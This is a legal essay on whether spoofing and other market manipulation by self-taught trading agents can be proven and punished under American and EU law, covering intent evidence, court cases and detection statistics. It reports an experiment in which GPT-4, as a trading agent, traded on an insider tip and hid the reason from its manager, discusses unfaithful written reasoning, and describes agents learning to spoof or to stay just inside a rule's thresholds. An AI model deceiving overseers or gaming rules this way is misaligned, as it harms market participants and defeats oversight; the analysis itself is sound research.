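The reward function is the easiest part of a learning agent to interpret. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using a program's goal-directedness as a substitute for a guilty mind, and looking for evidence of it in the reward function, the training data and similar records. A reward designed to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of specific intent to infringe. By the same reasoning, rewarding a trading agent for cancelled orders that move the price would be direct evidence of specific intent to manipulate.

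The method is much less useful when the reward is ordinary profit minus a risk penalty. *Operational Agency* also describes a program's goals as the encoded will of its human creators, so this kind of evidence concerns the designers and does not establish a separate intent in the agent.

Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a neural network's internal activity, might provide evidence about the agent itself. Suppose an investigator finds a signal inside the network that predicts how far a large order will tilt the book, and suppressing that signal makes the agent stop posting large orders but otherwise trade normally. This would be good evidence that a prediction of the tilt helped to produce the orders, and substantial evidence that the agent meets Ashton's condition of foreseeing the result. A signal that tracks only the current imbalance would be much weaker evidence,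 since almost any trading network would have one.

Ashton sees this access as a great advantage that courts don't have with human defendants. The judge in an English murder trial told the jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. An expert can look inside an algorithm, though this is more useful for a table with 33 states than for a large network, where the expert may find many signals and not be able to tell what most of them represent.

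### The written reasoning of language models

A language model can write out its reasoning before it trades, which seems like the closest thing to a confession. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues gave an early example in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023). They made GPT-4 the trading agent of a simulated company and pressured it to improve its results. It then received an inside tip about a profitable trade, although it had information that management disapproved of insider trading. GPT-4 made the trade and hid the real reason in its report to its manager, but its private notes recorded reasoning that the report left out.

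GPT-4 is now an old model, and the experiment is mainly of historical interest for showing that such behaviour could occur without an instruction to deceive. A prosecutor would want to use notes like these as prosecutors used Sarao's emails, but that works only if the notes reflect what produced the trade.

A model's written reasoning often does not reflect how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt, and models frequently used the hint to choose their answer without mentioning it in their reasoning. Models also sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. The written reasoning tends to be more reliable when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) likewise reports that reliability depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. An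 expert witness would therefore have to test the particular trading model on similar decisions.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three requirements for testing whether a model's written reasoning drives its answer. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, it must contain everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing the reasoning must change the answer. Suppose a trading model writes "a large bid will draw in buyers", posts a bid for 900 shares, and cancels it after a small sale. An investigator could replace the sentence with "the client needs 900 shares" and run the model again. If the model still cancels the bid after the small sale, the original sentence probably did not drive the trade.

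The investigator could also change the market instead of the notes. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes tests that alter the factor the model called decisive. The investigator might tell the trading model that nobody else looks at the order book. If the model posted the large bid to attract buyers, it should no longer post one.

Changes to a prompt can have unintended effects, however. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when Ward and colleagues asked it to, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, their behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. One likely explanation is that the added sentence, which named the explosive in English, made the model treat the request as dangerous. Similarly, a sentence about whether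 other traders watch the order book might make a trading model consider the rules against spoofing and drop the large bid for that reason.

A model's written reasoning is therefore better evidence when it matches the orders and passes these tests. An innocent explanation is weak evidence by itself, since models can leave out what influenced them. An incriminating explanation also needs support, since the messages written by Tran and Yu's trading models did not reliably predict the models' orders.

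### Awareness and legal personality

Many people would object that intent requires awareness and that a trading program has none. The criminal defence of automatism gives this objection some support, since it can excuse a person who causes harm while asleep. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a similar argument might apply to an agent that just looks up its next action in a table.

Ashton and Franklin reply that some laws, most of them about deception, depend on intent to identify the wrongful act. If courts refuse to look for intent in algorithms, those laws become unenforceable when an algorithm acts. They also report that ordinary people attribute intent to algorithms almost as readily as to humans. This suggests that jurors would understand the question, but their answer could still be wrong, because people also attribute intent to things that have none, such as a car that "doesn't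 want to start".

Ashton adds that the law already attributes crimes to companies, but a company's intent normally comes from its employees. A better reply is that intent has more than one function in manipulation law. It helps decide who deserves punishment, which seems to require awareness. It also separates decoys from genuine orders, and testing what the large orders achieve for the agent can help with that whether or not the agent is aware.

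Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, likewise avoid claims about consciousness. They propose scoring an AI system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, with more human oversight for systems with higher averages. The scores describe a system in general, not its reasons for a particular order, so a simple Q-learner could spoof despite scoring low, while a sophisticated agent that scores high could trade honestly. Chiappetta and Mahari also say that nobody has yet validated the scale.

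Even if a test could identify intent perfectly, software is not a legal person. It cannot commit a crime, so its owner cannot be an accessory to one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers several reforms, including a broader definition of intent, legal personality for AI agents, and a rule that treats an agent's conduct as equivalent to a human's. Punishing the agent would achieve little, because somebody could start another copy under a new identity. The equivalence rule makes more sense if the firm is punished, but the firm would then be punished for an intent that none of its employees had.

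Even without reform, the tests could provide evidence about people. Ashton suggests that proof of an agent's intent would make it harder for its owner to claim ignorance. That is persuasive only if the owner had seen the test results before leaving the agent running.

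## Laws that define manipulation by its effect

American law is difficult to apply to a learning agent because it requires a guilty state of mind, and perhaps nobody had one. European law defines manipulation by the impression that orders give to other traders, so a regulator can fine a firm for misleading orders without proving that anybody meant to mislead. However, courts have found it hard to decide whether an order was misleading without considering what the trader wanted.

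### Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), or Market Abuse Regulation, prohibits market manipulation and defines it in Article 12. An order, a trade or "any other behaviour" is manipulation if it does one of two things:

1. It gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply of, demand for or price of a financial instrument.
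2. It secures, or is likely to secure, the price at an abnormal or artificial level.

The definition doesn't mention intent, and a likely effect is enough. According to *Market manipulation prohibition under REMIT*, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, confirmed in 2021 that a likely effect is also enough under a parallel rule on wholesale energy. Azzutti cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that it is irrelevant how long the artificial price lasts, which matters for programs that can move a price and let it return within a second.

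Traders have a defence if they can establish both that they acted for legitimate reasons and that their conduct conforms with an accepted market practice. A practice counts as accepted only if a regulator has recognised it under a procedure in Article 13.

The article also gives examples of manipulation, one of which mentions algorithmic and high-frequency trading and covers orders that make it harder for other people to identify genuine ones. These orders must still have one of the two effects, so the example sets no separate standard for programs.

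Annex I adds a list of warning signs for regulators. They include price changes that soon reverse, trades that leave the shares with the same owner, and orders that change how the order book looks and are removed before execution. None of them proves manipulation by itself. The definition of manipulation does not contain the word "intention", but a supplementary EU regulation from 2016 describes a spoofer's large orders as orders "with no intention to be executed".

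Britain kept Article 12 when it left the EU. The EU has amended its version of the regulation several times, and the latest consolidated text dates from 5 June 2026.

### The Da Vinci case

In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Da Vinci Invest Ltd* (2015), the High Court in London judged a layering scheme under an older British provision with almost the same wording. In August 2010 Da Vinci, a fund manager, let three traders in Budapest use its money to speculate on London shares in return for half the profits. They traded contracts for differences, which pay out according to how a share price moves, and the broker automatically copied each of their orders onto an exchange.

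The judge, Mr Justice Snowden, examined several minutes of their trading in Aquarius Platinum on 6 December 2010. The traders posted four orders to sell 100 shares each, with each order priced slightly below the last, and four larger sell orders, totalling more than 30,000 shares, further from the best price. The price fell. After more orders of this kind, they bought 6,000 shares, 300 of them from themselves, and cancelled the sell orders. Within three minutes they had posted orders to buy 62,726 shares and the price had risen. They then sold 12,812 shares.

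The FCA's investigator found 1,862 bursts of trading with at least 75 orders each. He drew 25 at random and chose two more himself. In these 27 bursts, the traders cancelled about eight shares for every one traded in their large orders, but only one for every three traded in their small orders. A statistician testified that he was 95 percent confident that more than 90 percent of all the bursts were of the same kind. This was much better evidence than the ten unexplained examples in the FCA's later decision against Diego Urra.

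Snowden held that the definition requires no state of mind, and that the FCA didn't have to produce a trader who had been misled. Da Vinci was responsible for the orders because the traders had placed them on its behalf, whatever its directors knew. Snowden extended this reasoning to computer programs. Rules based on intent give firms an incentive not to watch their traders and automated systems. If liability depended on the directors' knowledge, he wrote, firms would gain by "paying as little attention as possible" to them.

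The traders said an algorithm had generated their trading signals, but they had destroyed it when the regulator intervened. Coscia's prosecutors relied heavily on the rules in his software, but the FCA could prove its case without any code because the exchanges and brokers had records of the orders.

Da Vinci's state of mind mattered only when the judge considered the penalty. Under the British law of the time, a firm could avoid a penalty if it reasonably believed that its conduct was not abusive, or had taken all reasonable precautions. Da Vinci's managing director had done no background checks on the traders, and the firm monitored only their profits and the size of their positions. "We never thought about market manipulation," he testified. Snowden ruled that assuming without question that all was well did not count as a reasonable belief. He called the firm's approach "irresponsible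 and reckless", but did not find that the director had deliberately looked away.

The penalty began with the £323,159 in profit that Da Vinci had kept. The judge added £1,033,095, which was three times its agreed share of the gross profits. The multiplier of three reflected the seriousness of the misconduct, including the recklessness. The judge then increased the £1,033,095 by 10 percent because regulators had already published warnings about layering. The total, rounded up, was £1.46 million. According to the FCA, the traders' own company had to pay £5 million and the three men between £290,000 and £410,000 each.

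### What makes a signal false

The judge in *Da Vinci* required no proof of intent, but he made a finding about the traders' purpose. He called the impression false because he inferred, from the cancellations and the trades at a loss, that the traders had not really wanted to buy or sell what their orders indicated.

Another High Court judge, Andrew Baker, explained the connection in a 2020 dispute between Burford Capital and the London Stock Exchange. He imagined two sellers who each offer shares at £10 and then withdraw the offer. One wanted to sell at £10 and found no buyer, while the other never wanted to sell and was trying to push the price down. Their orders look identical, but only the second seller has sent a false signal. In his view, the signal an order gives is an objective question, but whether that signal is true can depend on what the trader intended. The second seller can't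 use not realising that they were sending a false signal as a defence.

The Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the FCA's decisions, quoted this passage at length in its decision on Urra's case, *Lopez Gonzalez Sheth Urra v The FCA* (2025). The case concerned 233 episodes in the summer of 2016 involving Urra and two colleagues on the bond desk of Mizuho International. The traders did not dispute what orders they had placed. Urra and Poojan Sheth said their large orders were meant to attract banks that urgently needed to hedge, and Jorge Lopez Gonzalez said he was hedging in advance of client business.

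The FCA based its case partly on a comparison with other market participants. It alleged that the three had cancelled 98.5 percent of their large orders before any part traded, while other participants cancelled about 28 percent. It also alleged that the three had placed fewer than 2 percent of these orders at the best price, while others placed 80 percent of theirs there.

In July 2025 the Upper Tribunal found that all three had deliberately and dishonestly manipulated the market, and it upheld their bans from the industry. It reduced Urra's penalty from £395,500 to £223,400 and Sheth's from £100,000 to £57,600, and left Lopez's at £100,000.

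As far as its published case shows, the FCA therefore won without an email describing a plan to spoof. But the hearing took 14 days and came more than eight years after the trades. Much of it concerned whether the traders' explanations were believable, both because the FCA wanted to ban the traders for dishonesty and because the explanations, if true, would have made the signals true as well.

### The self-taught agent under Article 12

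Suppose the market maker from Cartea's model trades Cisco shares on a European exchange and has shares to sell. In an average order book, it posts an order to buy 2,100 shares at the best bid. In the next interval it posts its sell order.

Placing the buy order is enough for Article 12 to apply. Orders in the model expire on a timer, which was a difficulty under the American spoofing ban, but Article 12 doesn't require anyone to cancel the order.

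The order raises the volume imbalance from 0.01 to 0.34, just enough to make the book buy-heavy. A regulator could use the Nasdaq fill rates and simulations such as Wang and Wellman's to argue that the order was likely to signal strong demand.

It is harder to decide whether the signal was false. The firm could cite Baker's two sellers and argue that it resembles neither, because nobody at the firm had any intention about this order. The best reply is that the order signalled demand for 2,100 shares when no such demand existed. The lack of human intention helps the defendant under the American ban, but it can help the regulator under Article 12, because the regulator has to show only that nobody wanted the shares the order offered to buy.

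Taken literally, that argument would also make an automated trading firm's honest orders false, because nobody at the firm thinks about those individually either. A court would need some substitute for the trader's wish to trade, such as whether the firm had a use for the shares on the terms its program offered.

The reward function could provide the evidence. If the whole order filled, the agent would gain half a cent per share, or $10.50. With an α of 0.01 cents, its penalty for holding 2,100 shares would be about $440 in every five-second interval. Even with a tenth of that α, the penalty would be $44 per interval. Under the builder's own formula, the penalty for a complete fill would therefore far exceed the gain. An honest market maker that could hold 2,100 shares would have a formula, or at least a position limit, that allowed for them.

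The same calculation helps with the Amazon agent, which seemed to lack the intent to cancel because it gained when one share of its large order filled. The agent had a use for that one share but probably not for the full size it displayed, and that size misled other traders.

The firm could then try the defence. Making markets is a legitimate reason to post orders, but it doesn't explain why this order had to be so large, and a regulator is unlikely to have accepted decoy orders as a market practice. The defence therefore makes purpose relevant again, but only slightly. Honest traders mostly don't need it, because their orders give true signals.

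The second effect in Article 12, an artificial price, fits agents that manipulate with real trades. A regulator could argue that the benchmark manipulator in Shearer and Rauterberg's experiment secured such a price without having to show that any order was false. The regulator would still have to define what an artificial price is.

Under the reasoning in *Da Vinci*, the firm on whose behalf the program traded is responsible. Snowden said that it made no difference whether a trader was an employee or an outside contractor, so a firm that bought its agent from a software company would probably be responsible too. The position of individuals is less clear. Azzutti notes that liability can extend to people who took part in the firm's decision to engage in the prohibited conduct. But nobody decided that the agent should spoof, including the head of trading who approved its release.

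A careful firm whose agent spoofed despite good tests could therefore be liable under Article 12, but not under any American rule based on intent. A regulator can still take the firm's care into account when setting the penalty, as the judge took Da Vinci's lack of care into account.

### One order among thousands

The agent could also split its order for 2,100 shares into 21 orders for 100. Together they would change the order book's imbalance just as much, but the first alone would move it only from 0.01 to 0.03. A regulator would find it very hard to show that this one order was likely to mislead anybody. It would have to assess the orders together, which Article 12 allows because it covers behaviour as well as individual orders. In *Da Vinci*, the judge looked at whole cycles of buying and selling, during which the traders accounted for most of the increase in orders near the best price.

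A regulator can use random sampling, as in *Da Vinci*, to prove a pattern across thousands of orders. This works best if one strategy produced them all. Snowden was not surprised that the samples looked alike, since the traders said they had used the same algorithm throughout. An agent that keeps learning after its release may spoof in March and stop by May. The regulator would then need a separate sample for each version of the policy, and might not know when one version replaced another.

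It is harder to treat orders from several firms as a single manipulation. When Cartea and colleagues let two agents trade in the same market, one sometimes left the misleading orders to the other and profited from them. The profiting agent's own orders gave no false signal, so Article 12 probably doesn't cover it unless the two acted together in some legal sense. The same goes for agents that learn to earn more by trading less.

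### Criminal cases

The penalties under the Market Abuse Regulation are administrative, such as fines and professional bans. A separate EU directive on criminal sanctions, also from 2014, requires member states to treat manipulation as a crime if it is serious and intentional, with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years. According to Azzutti, a criminal prosecutor must also prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the conduct actually affected the market, while a likely effect is enough in an administrative case.

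The directive also makes a company liable when a lack of supervision allowed somebody to commit the offence for the company's benefit. But this liability requires an offence, and there may not be one if nobody intended the agent's orders. The directive's minimum requirements therefore leave the same gap as American criminal law. Member states may also punish recklessness, which could cover a firm that knew its agent might spoof and released it without testing it.

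It is reasonable to require more for a prison sentence than for a fine, and the gap does little harm where the authorities can bring an administrative case instead. But some member states may not offer that option. A state that already had criminal penalties for a violation by July 2016 does not have to provide administrative ones. If it relied on this exemption and punished only intentional manipulation, the authorities could have no case when an agent taught itself to manipulate.

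### Whether the European rules are enough

Azzutti doubts that the EU can deter manipulation by trading agents and warns that they may operate in a "quasi-lawless" market. He argues that the definition of manipulation is vague because it doesn't say how large a distortion must be, and that telling manipulation from honest trading usually requires some evidence of the trader's motives or at least of negligence. He also objects that enforcement is divided among national authorities that apply different rules. For example, Italy requires fault even in administrative cases, and Germany has no criminal liability for companies. A firm could exploit these differences by choosing where to trade, and an agent active in several countries could leave each authority with only part of the evidence.

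"Quasi-lawless" is an exaggeration, at least for administrative cases. *Da Vinci* shows that a court can hold a firm responsible for orders its management knew nothing about, which is the hardest step for an American prosecutor facing a learning agent. Azzutti is more convincing about motives, as the Mizuho case shows. His point about Italy also matters to the careful firm, which might be liable for the same orders in one member state but not in another.

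By contrast, Filippo Annunziata, a professor of financial markets law at Bocconi University in Milan, says the EU's current rules "shouldn't be revised". In Butler's *Trading bots are evolving*, a Euronews article, he compares supervisors to tortoises chasing hares and says he thinks they need better tools for finding manipulation. A spokesperson for the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the national regulators, told Butler that manipulation by AI programs was "a realistic concern" but that the authority had no specific information that it was already happening.

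Both scholars want better surveillance, but they disagree about whether Article 12 is clear enough to apply once a supervisor has found a suspicious pattern. The British cases can't settle this, because the judges in *Da Vinci* and the Mizuho case concluded that the traders had known what their orders were for. The FCA likewise treated Coscia's layering on a London futures exchange, which used a program he had designed, as deliberate abuse. No court has yet had to decide whether an order gives a false signal when a learned policy produced it and nobody had planned it.

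Annunziata also suggests that developers build circuit breakers into their trading programs to stop the programs before they manipulate the market. That would help with an agent nobody is watching, but a circuit breaker needs a precise pattern to react to, such as a large order on one side of the book and a fill on the other. Article 12 doesn't provide one, and the indicators in Annex I are too general to turn directly into code.

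## Proposals to judge orders by conduct or harm

Under Article 12, whether a signal is false can still depend on what the trader wanted. Several American legal scholars have proposed doing without intent altogether. Some would instead look at the trading behaviour itself, some at the harm that follows, and some at how careful the people behind the program were.

### Behaviour, harm or care

Michael Barr and colleagues would add a form of liability based on trading behaviour alone. A regulator would compare a firm's orders with a description of forbidden trading, and would not have to prove intent or show that the orders had moved a price. Manipulation law now requires strong proof because its penalties are severe. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, Rauterberg (2025), who has studied trading algorithms with Barr, suggests sanctions better suited to this approach,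 with more emphasis on supervision and lighter penalties for undesirable trading that shows no sign of malice. The firm that sent the orders would presumably pay the penalty.

The legal scholar Gina-Gail Fletcher argued in 2021 that the law should drop the scienter requirement and look at the harm an algorithm does to the market. She wants to deter manipulation, which won't work if manipulators expect to escape liability by blaming their programs, so the certainty of a penalty matters as well as its size. The firm running the algorithm would be the obvious party to pay, perhaps in proportion to the loss.

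Harm is hard to measure, even in a simple case. In the spoofing example at the beginning, a buyer paid $20.04 each for 100 shares because a decoy order made the price seem likely to rise. The midpoint without the decoy was $20.025, so by that measure the buyer overpaid by $1.50. But before the spoofer arrived, the cheapest shares on offer cost $20.05, so a buyer who would have bought anyway saved $1. The harm depends on what the buyer would otherwise have done, which the trading record doesn't show.

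An honest trader can also cause the same harm as a spoofer. If the order for 900 shares had been genuine and its owner had withdrawn it because of bad news, the buyer would have lost just as much. A pure harm test would hold the honest trader liable too. In some cases, such as the benchmark experiment, the harm falls mainly on people outside the market. Rauterberg points out that the other traders there had no incentive to report the manipulator because they benefited from its losing trades.

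Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, treat AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks but have no intentions in the human sense. They therefore suggest either legally presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or asking whether the people responsible for the program took reasonable care.

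The presumption would work badly for spoofing because cancellation is a foreseeable consequence of posting almost any limit order, so every automated market maker would be presumed to intend its cancellations. The presumption is more useful for intent to mislead, because only some orders foreseeably mislead anyone. Gervais and Nay propose a more selective version, in which courts would weigh several factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one particular legal purpose.

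The standard of reasonable care fits trading better. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and use a program. Liability could fall on the firm that trades with an agent, the developer who trained it, or a company that hosts it for others. Ayres and Balkin compare a harmful program to a defectively designed product, so the usual sanction would be compensation for the damage. A firm that released a trading agent without testing it could be liable even if nobody suspected that the agent would spoof. A firm that took reasonable care would probably not be liable if its agent spoofed unexpectedly.

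Their main argument for treating software more strictly than people is that the usual reason for leniency doesn't apply. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the U.S. Supreme Court required proof of a guilty state of mind partly because people who fear punishment also hold back lawful speech. A program doesn't fear punishment, so a strict standard can't discourage it from lawful trading. But a firm worried about liability could tell its program to post fewer and smaller orders, which would worsen prices for everyone who wanted to trade.

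Under the reasonable-care standard, a firm whose program placed orders carelessly could be liable, while a trader who placed identical orders by hand would violate the spoofing ban only by intending to cancel them. Ayres and Balkin want to prevent people from escaping a duty by replacing a human with software, but under their rule a firm might try to escape the duty of care by having a person click to approve each of its program's orders.

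The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a Senate bill introduced in December 2023, came close to this standard. The bill would have made anyone who deployed an AI system strictly liable for its violations of securities law unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Rauterberg describes this as essentially a negligence rule. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended.

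Deleting intent from an existing rule removes most of what separates manipulation from ordinary trading. Without the requirement of a purpose to induce others to trade, Section 9(a)(2) would prohibit a pension fund from buying enough shares to move the price. Without intent, the spoofing ban would cover nearly every trader, since nearly all of them place orders and cancel them. A rule that omits intent therefore has to describe the forbidden conduct in detail.

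### Writing a rule for spoofing

Suppose a regulator drafts the following rule. A firm violates it by completing this sequence at least 20 times in a day:

1. The firm has orders on one side of the book that total at least five times its orders on the other side.
2. One of the smaller orders fills while the larger ones are waiting.
3. Within five seconds of that fill, the firm cancels at least 90 percent of the larger orders.

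Time is measured from the fill because the time between placing and cancelling an order reveals so little. Once an order on the other side fills, a spoofer no longer needs the large decoy order, while an honest trader may still want their large order to trade.

The rule easily covers Coscia. In the copper trades, he bid for five contracts and posted sell orders for 184, almost 37 times as many, and he repeated such rounds tens of thousands of times in ten weeks. Urra's case is less clear. He offered 90 contracts, sold 30 of them, and only then posted an order to buy 444. That is 4.9 times his original sell order but 7.4 times the 60 contracts still unsold, so whether the ratio is high enough depends on which quantity is used. The rule would not cover him either way, because the FCA counted only 129 episodes in two months, about three per trading day.

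Lowering the daily minimum to three would cover him, but it would also cover many firms that trade all day on both sides of the book. For example, a market maker with too many shares might offer 1,000 at the best ask to reduce its holding and bid for only 100. Somebody then sells it another 100, which suggests that the price may be about to fall, so it withdraws the large sell order and reposts it one cent lower. It has now met all three conditions, and it may do so thousands of times a day.

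Gu, Wang and colleagues simulate a simple market maker in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*. Each time it returns to the market, it withdraws all its orders and posts a new ladder of single-share orders on both sides. With eight buy orders and eight sell orders, it doesn't meet the size condition. But if the regulator compared the waiting orders with the quantity that had just traded, the ratio would be eight to one and the market maker would meet it.

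One amendment is to ignore a cancellation if the firm immediately posts a similar order on the same side. This would protect both market makers, whose large orders move instead of disappearing. But it would also protect Sarao, who kept large sell orders in the book and moved them with the market to keep them from trading. The regulator could restrict the exemption to orders at the best price, where a fill is more likely. Even there, Sarao's back-of-book function could keep sending a large order to the end of the queue.

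### The gap between fill rates

It may be better to judge a trader's large orders together and ask whether they ever trade. Coscia's prosecutors relied on the gap between the fill rates of his large and small orders, and similar figures exist for other cases:

| Trader | Large orders filled | Small or genuine orders filled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% | 445 |
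| Smith, JPMorgan | 0.18% | 79.11% | 440 |
| Nowak, JPMorgan | 0.22% | 90.11% | 410 |
| Da Vinci's traders | About 11% | About 75% | 7 |

The figures are not perfectly comparable, since those for Coscia count orders and the others count contracts or shares. But the table shows that a threshold based on the most notorious cases could miss others. A rule that required a hundredfold gap would easily cover the first three cases but miss Da Vinci, while one that required a fivefold gap would cover all four.

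A fivefold gap can also arise innocently. A patient investor might post large buy orders well below the market, hoping for a bargain, and use small orders at the best price to trade quickly. Hardly any of the large orders would fill, but the investor would have no reason to withdraw them whenever a small sell order filled. The market maker that moves its quotes does withdraw its large orders after such a fill, but they trade reasonably often. The gap therefore has to be considered together with the sequence of a fill and a cancellation.

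With both tests in place, the rule would clear most honest traders, but a hedger could still violate it. Suppose a bank's hedging desk posts an order to buy 500 futures contracts for a client's planned trade, while another desk at the bank is trying to sell 50. The 50 contracts sell, the client backs out two seconds later, and the hedging desk cancels its order. If this happens once, the bank has not violated the rule, which requires a set number of repetitions. But a desk whose clients often change their minds could repeat this pattern many times, and its large orders would hardly ever fill.

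Jorge Lopez Gonzalez, one of the Mizuho traders, gave a similar explanation, which the Upper Tribunal rejected only after a 14-day hearing. A rule based purely on conduct would make such a hearing unnecessary. That is a major advantage when the trader is lying, but it also means that a trader whose explanation is true could not use it as a defence.

### Agents that don't follow the script

The agent in Cartea's model posts its sell order only after its large buy order has expired. The two orders are never in the book together, so the draft rule would miss the agent.

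The regulator could treat an expiry as a cancellation and count any fill on the other side within ten seconds before or after the large order disappears. The amended rule would cover the Amazon agent, which gained when its large order filled and so seemed to lack the intent to cancel, because the rule doesn't depend on which result the agent preferred. If one share of a 2,000-share order fills, the agent still withdraws 99.95 percent of it. The regulator should therefore measure fill rates in shares, since a count of orders would treat the whole order as filled and hide how little of it traded.

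The amendment also covers more traders who act honestly. A trader who tries to buy, hears bad news, cancels and then sells has completed the same sequence. Traders often change their minds in a fast market, so the regulator would have to rely even more on repetition and the fill gap.

Spoofers can also use published numbers to work out how to comply. In an average Cisco book, an agent with 100 shares to sell at the best ask would need a decoy of at least 2,211 shares, about 22 times its genuine order, to make the book buy-heavy. But an agent that wanted to sell 671 shares would need a decoy of only 3,353, which is 4.997 times as large and therefore legal under the draft rule. The agent could keep deceiving people by selling in larger quantities. Other agents could wait six seconds before cancelling, or stop after the nineteenth sequence of the day.

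An agent could learn these tricks without anyone teaching it. A firm might deduct a fine from the agent's reward whenever the agent broke the rule in training. Order sequences just inside the rule's limits would keep their profits and avoid the fine, so training would lead the agent towards them. The firm could still truthfully say that it had trained the agent to obey the law.

A secret threshold would be harder to exploit, but punishing a firm for crossing a line it could not see would be unfair. The regulator could instead keep its alert settings secret and publish only the standard for liability. It could also let the penalty rise gradually with the size of the decoy and the fill gap, so that an agent would gain little by shrinking its decoy from 5.1 to 4.9 times the size of its genuine order. A separate ban on evasion would be less helpful, since evasion normally means deliberate avoidance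 and the regulator would again have to prove intent.

A conduct rule would probably be harder to write for manipulation by real trades, because there may be no decoy to describe. Cornerstone Research's *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims* points out that hedging, index rebalancing and the duty to get clients a good price often produce the same patterns around a benchmark as manipulation. For example, an index fund that buys heavily just before the close may do so because it needs the closing price.

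### How well software recognises spoofing

A regulator could train a program to recognise spoofing from examples instead of writing the pattern down by hand, but there are few confirmed examples, so researchers often make their own. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lin and Yang, 2025) inserted artificial spoofing into a day of Nasdaq trading data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel shares. Each spoofing sequence had one genuine order and 10 to 15 decoy orders spread over five price levels. The decoys disappeared a tenth to half a second after the genuine order filled.

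Lin and Yang trained a neural network to summarise the order book, then gave its summaries to a second program that looked for unusual activity. Their best detector found 95.2 percent of the manipulated orders in the test data, but only 40.2 percent of its alerts were correct, even though about one order in 20 was part of a manipulation. These figures imply that it flagged about 7.5 percent of the honest orders. Lin and Yang had given much more weight to missed manipulation than to false alarms, so a stricter setting would have produced fewer alerts but also caught fewer manipulated orders.

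Decoys placed behind the best price were harder to find. On a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the best detector scored 0.675 for all decoys but 0.451 for these. Spoofers have good reason to place decoys there, since those orders are less likely to fill.

Real spoofing may also look quite different from the artificial kind, and a test on inserted examples measures only how well a program finds the pattern its makers had in mind. In Lin and Yang's sequences, the decoys together were at most three times as large as the genuine order, so the draft rule would miss all of these sequences. Their detector might in turn miss an agent that used one huge order instead of a dozen small ones.

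Reported accuracy can also be misleading. If one sequence in 10,000 is spoofing, a program that never raises an alert is 99.99 percent accurate. Kularatnam and Stathaki (2024), in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on examples labelled by another algorithm. The network reached 91 percent accuracy when every example was labelled as spoofing and it only had to tell the buy side from the sell side. When they added ordinary order books, accuracy fell only to 86 percent, but the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 80 to 46 percent.

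### How easily a book can be spoofed

Fabre and Challet tested whether each new buy order would help a spoofer. They imagined a trader with $100 of cryptocurrency to sell and calculated the trader's expected result with and without the order in the book, including fees and the risk that the buy order would fill. If the order improved the result, they labelled it suspicious.

They applied this method to 88.3 million orders from four days of trading on the exchange Coinbase, and it flagged 7 percent of them. It flagged 31 percent of large orders (those worth at least $4,500), or about 2.7 million. Some of these came in quick bursts of identical round sizes, which suggests a single sender, but the data didn't identify the traders. Market makers also post orders at several prices at once. A rule against orders that could profitably mislead somebody would therefore prohibit nearly a third of the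 large orders in this market, and most of those prohibited may have been honest.

None of the large orders they flagged was at the best price, so a detector built on the usual imbalance formula would have missed them all. But the agents in Cartea's model post their decoys at the best price. A surveillance program therefore has to watch several price levels, including the best price, where a learning agent might behave differently from a cautious human spoofer.

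The same decoy can also do much more damage in one market than in another. Gu and colleagues simulated nine markets, varying liquidity through the market maker's spread and the distance between its orders. Half of the other 24 traders ignored the order book and half learned from it. The spoofer repeatedly placed an order to buy 200 units just below the best bid and an order to sell one unit.

Spoofing was much less profitable in the most liquid markets and did less harm to other traders. Spoofers there were less ambitious and behaved more like ordinary traders. Under Fletcher's harm test, the same pair of orders might therefore be a serious violation in a thinly traded share and hardly a violation in a heavily traded one. That difference is reasonable for setting a penalty, but awkward for a firm that wants to know in advance what its agent may do. A conduct rule could use lower thresholds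 in less liquid markets, where a decoy of a given size has the most influence.

### One spoofing sequence in ten thousand

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if spoofing is rare. Suppose a market has 1,000,000 order sequences in a day, and 100 of them are spoofing. A detector catches 95 percent of the spoofing and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else:

| | Sequences | Flagged | Not flagged |
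|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 | 989,906 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are correct, fewer than one in a hundred. If the detector wrongly flagged 7.5 percent of the honest sequences, the rate implied by Lin and Yang's test on individual orders, it would raise about 75,000 false alerts, and one alert in 790 would be correct. If an analyst needed an hour to check each of the 10,094 alerts in the table, five analysts would need a year to check one day of trading.

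Counting alerts by trader, instead of judging each sequence separately, makes a spoofer much easier to identify. Suppose 1,000 traders each send 1,000 of the sequences, and one trader does all the spoofing. An honest trader would receive 10 false alerts on average. The spoofer would receive 104, 95 correct and 9 false. A regulator that investigated everyone with more than 50 alerts would almost certainly find the spoofer and investigate nobody else.

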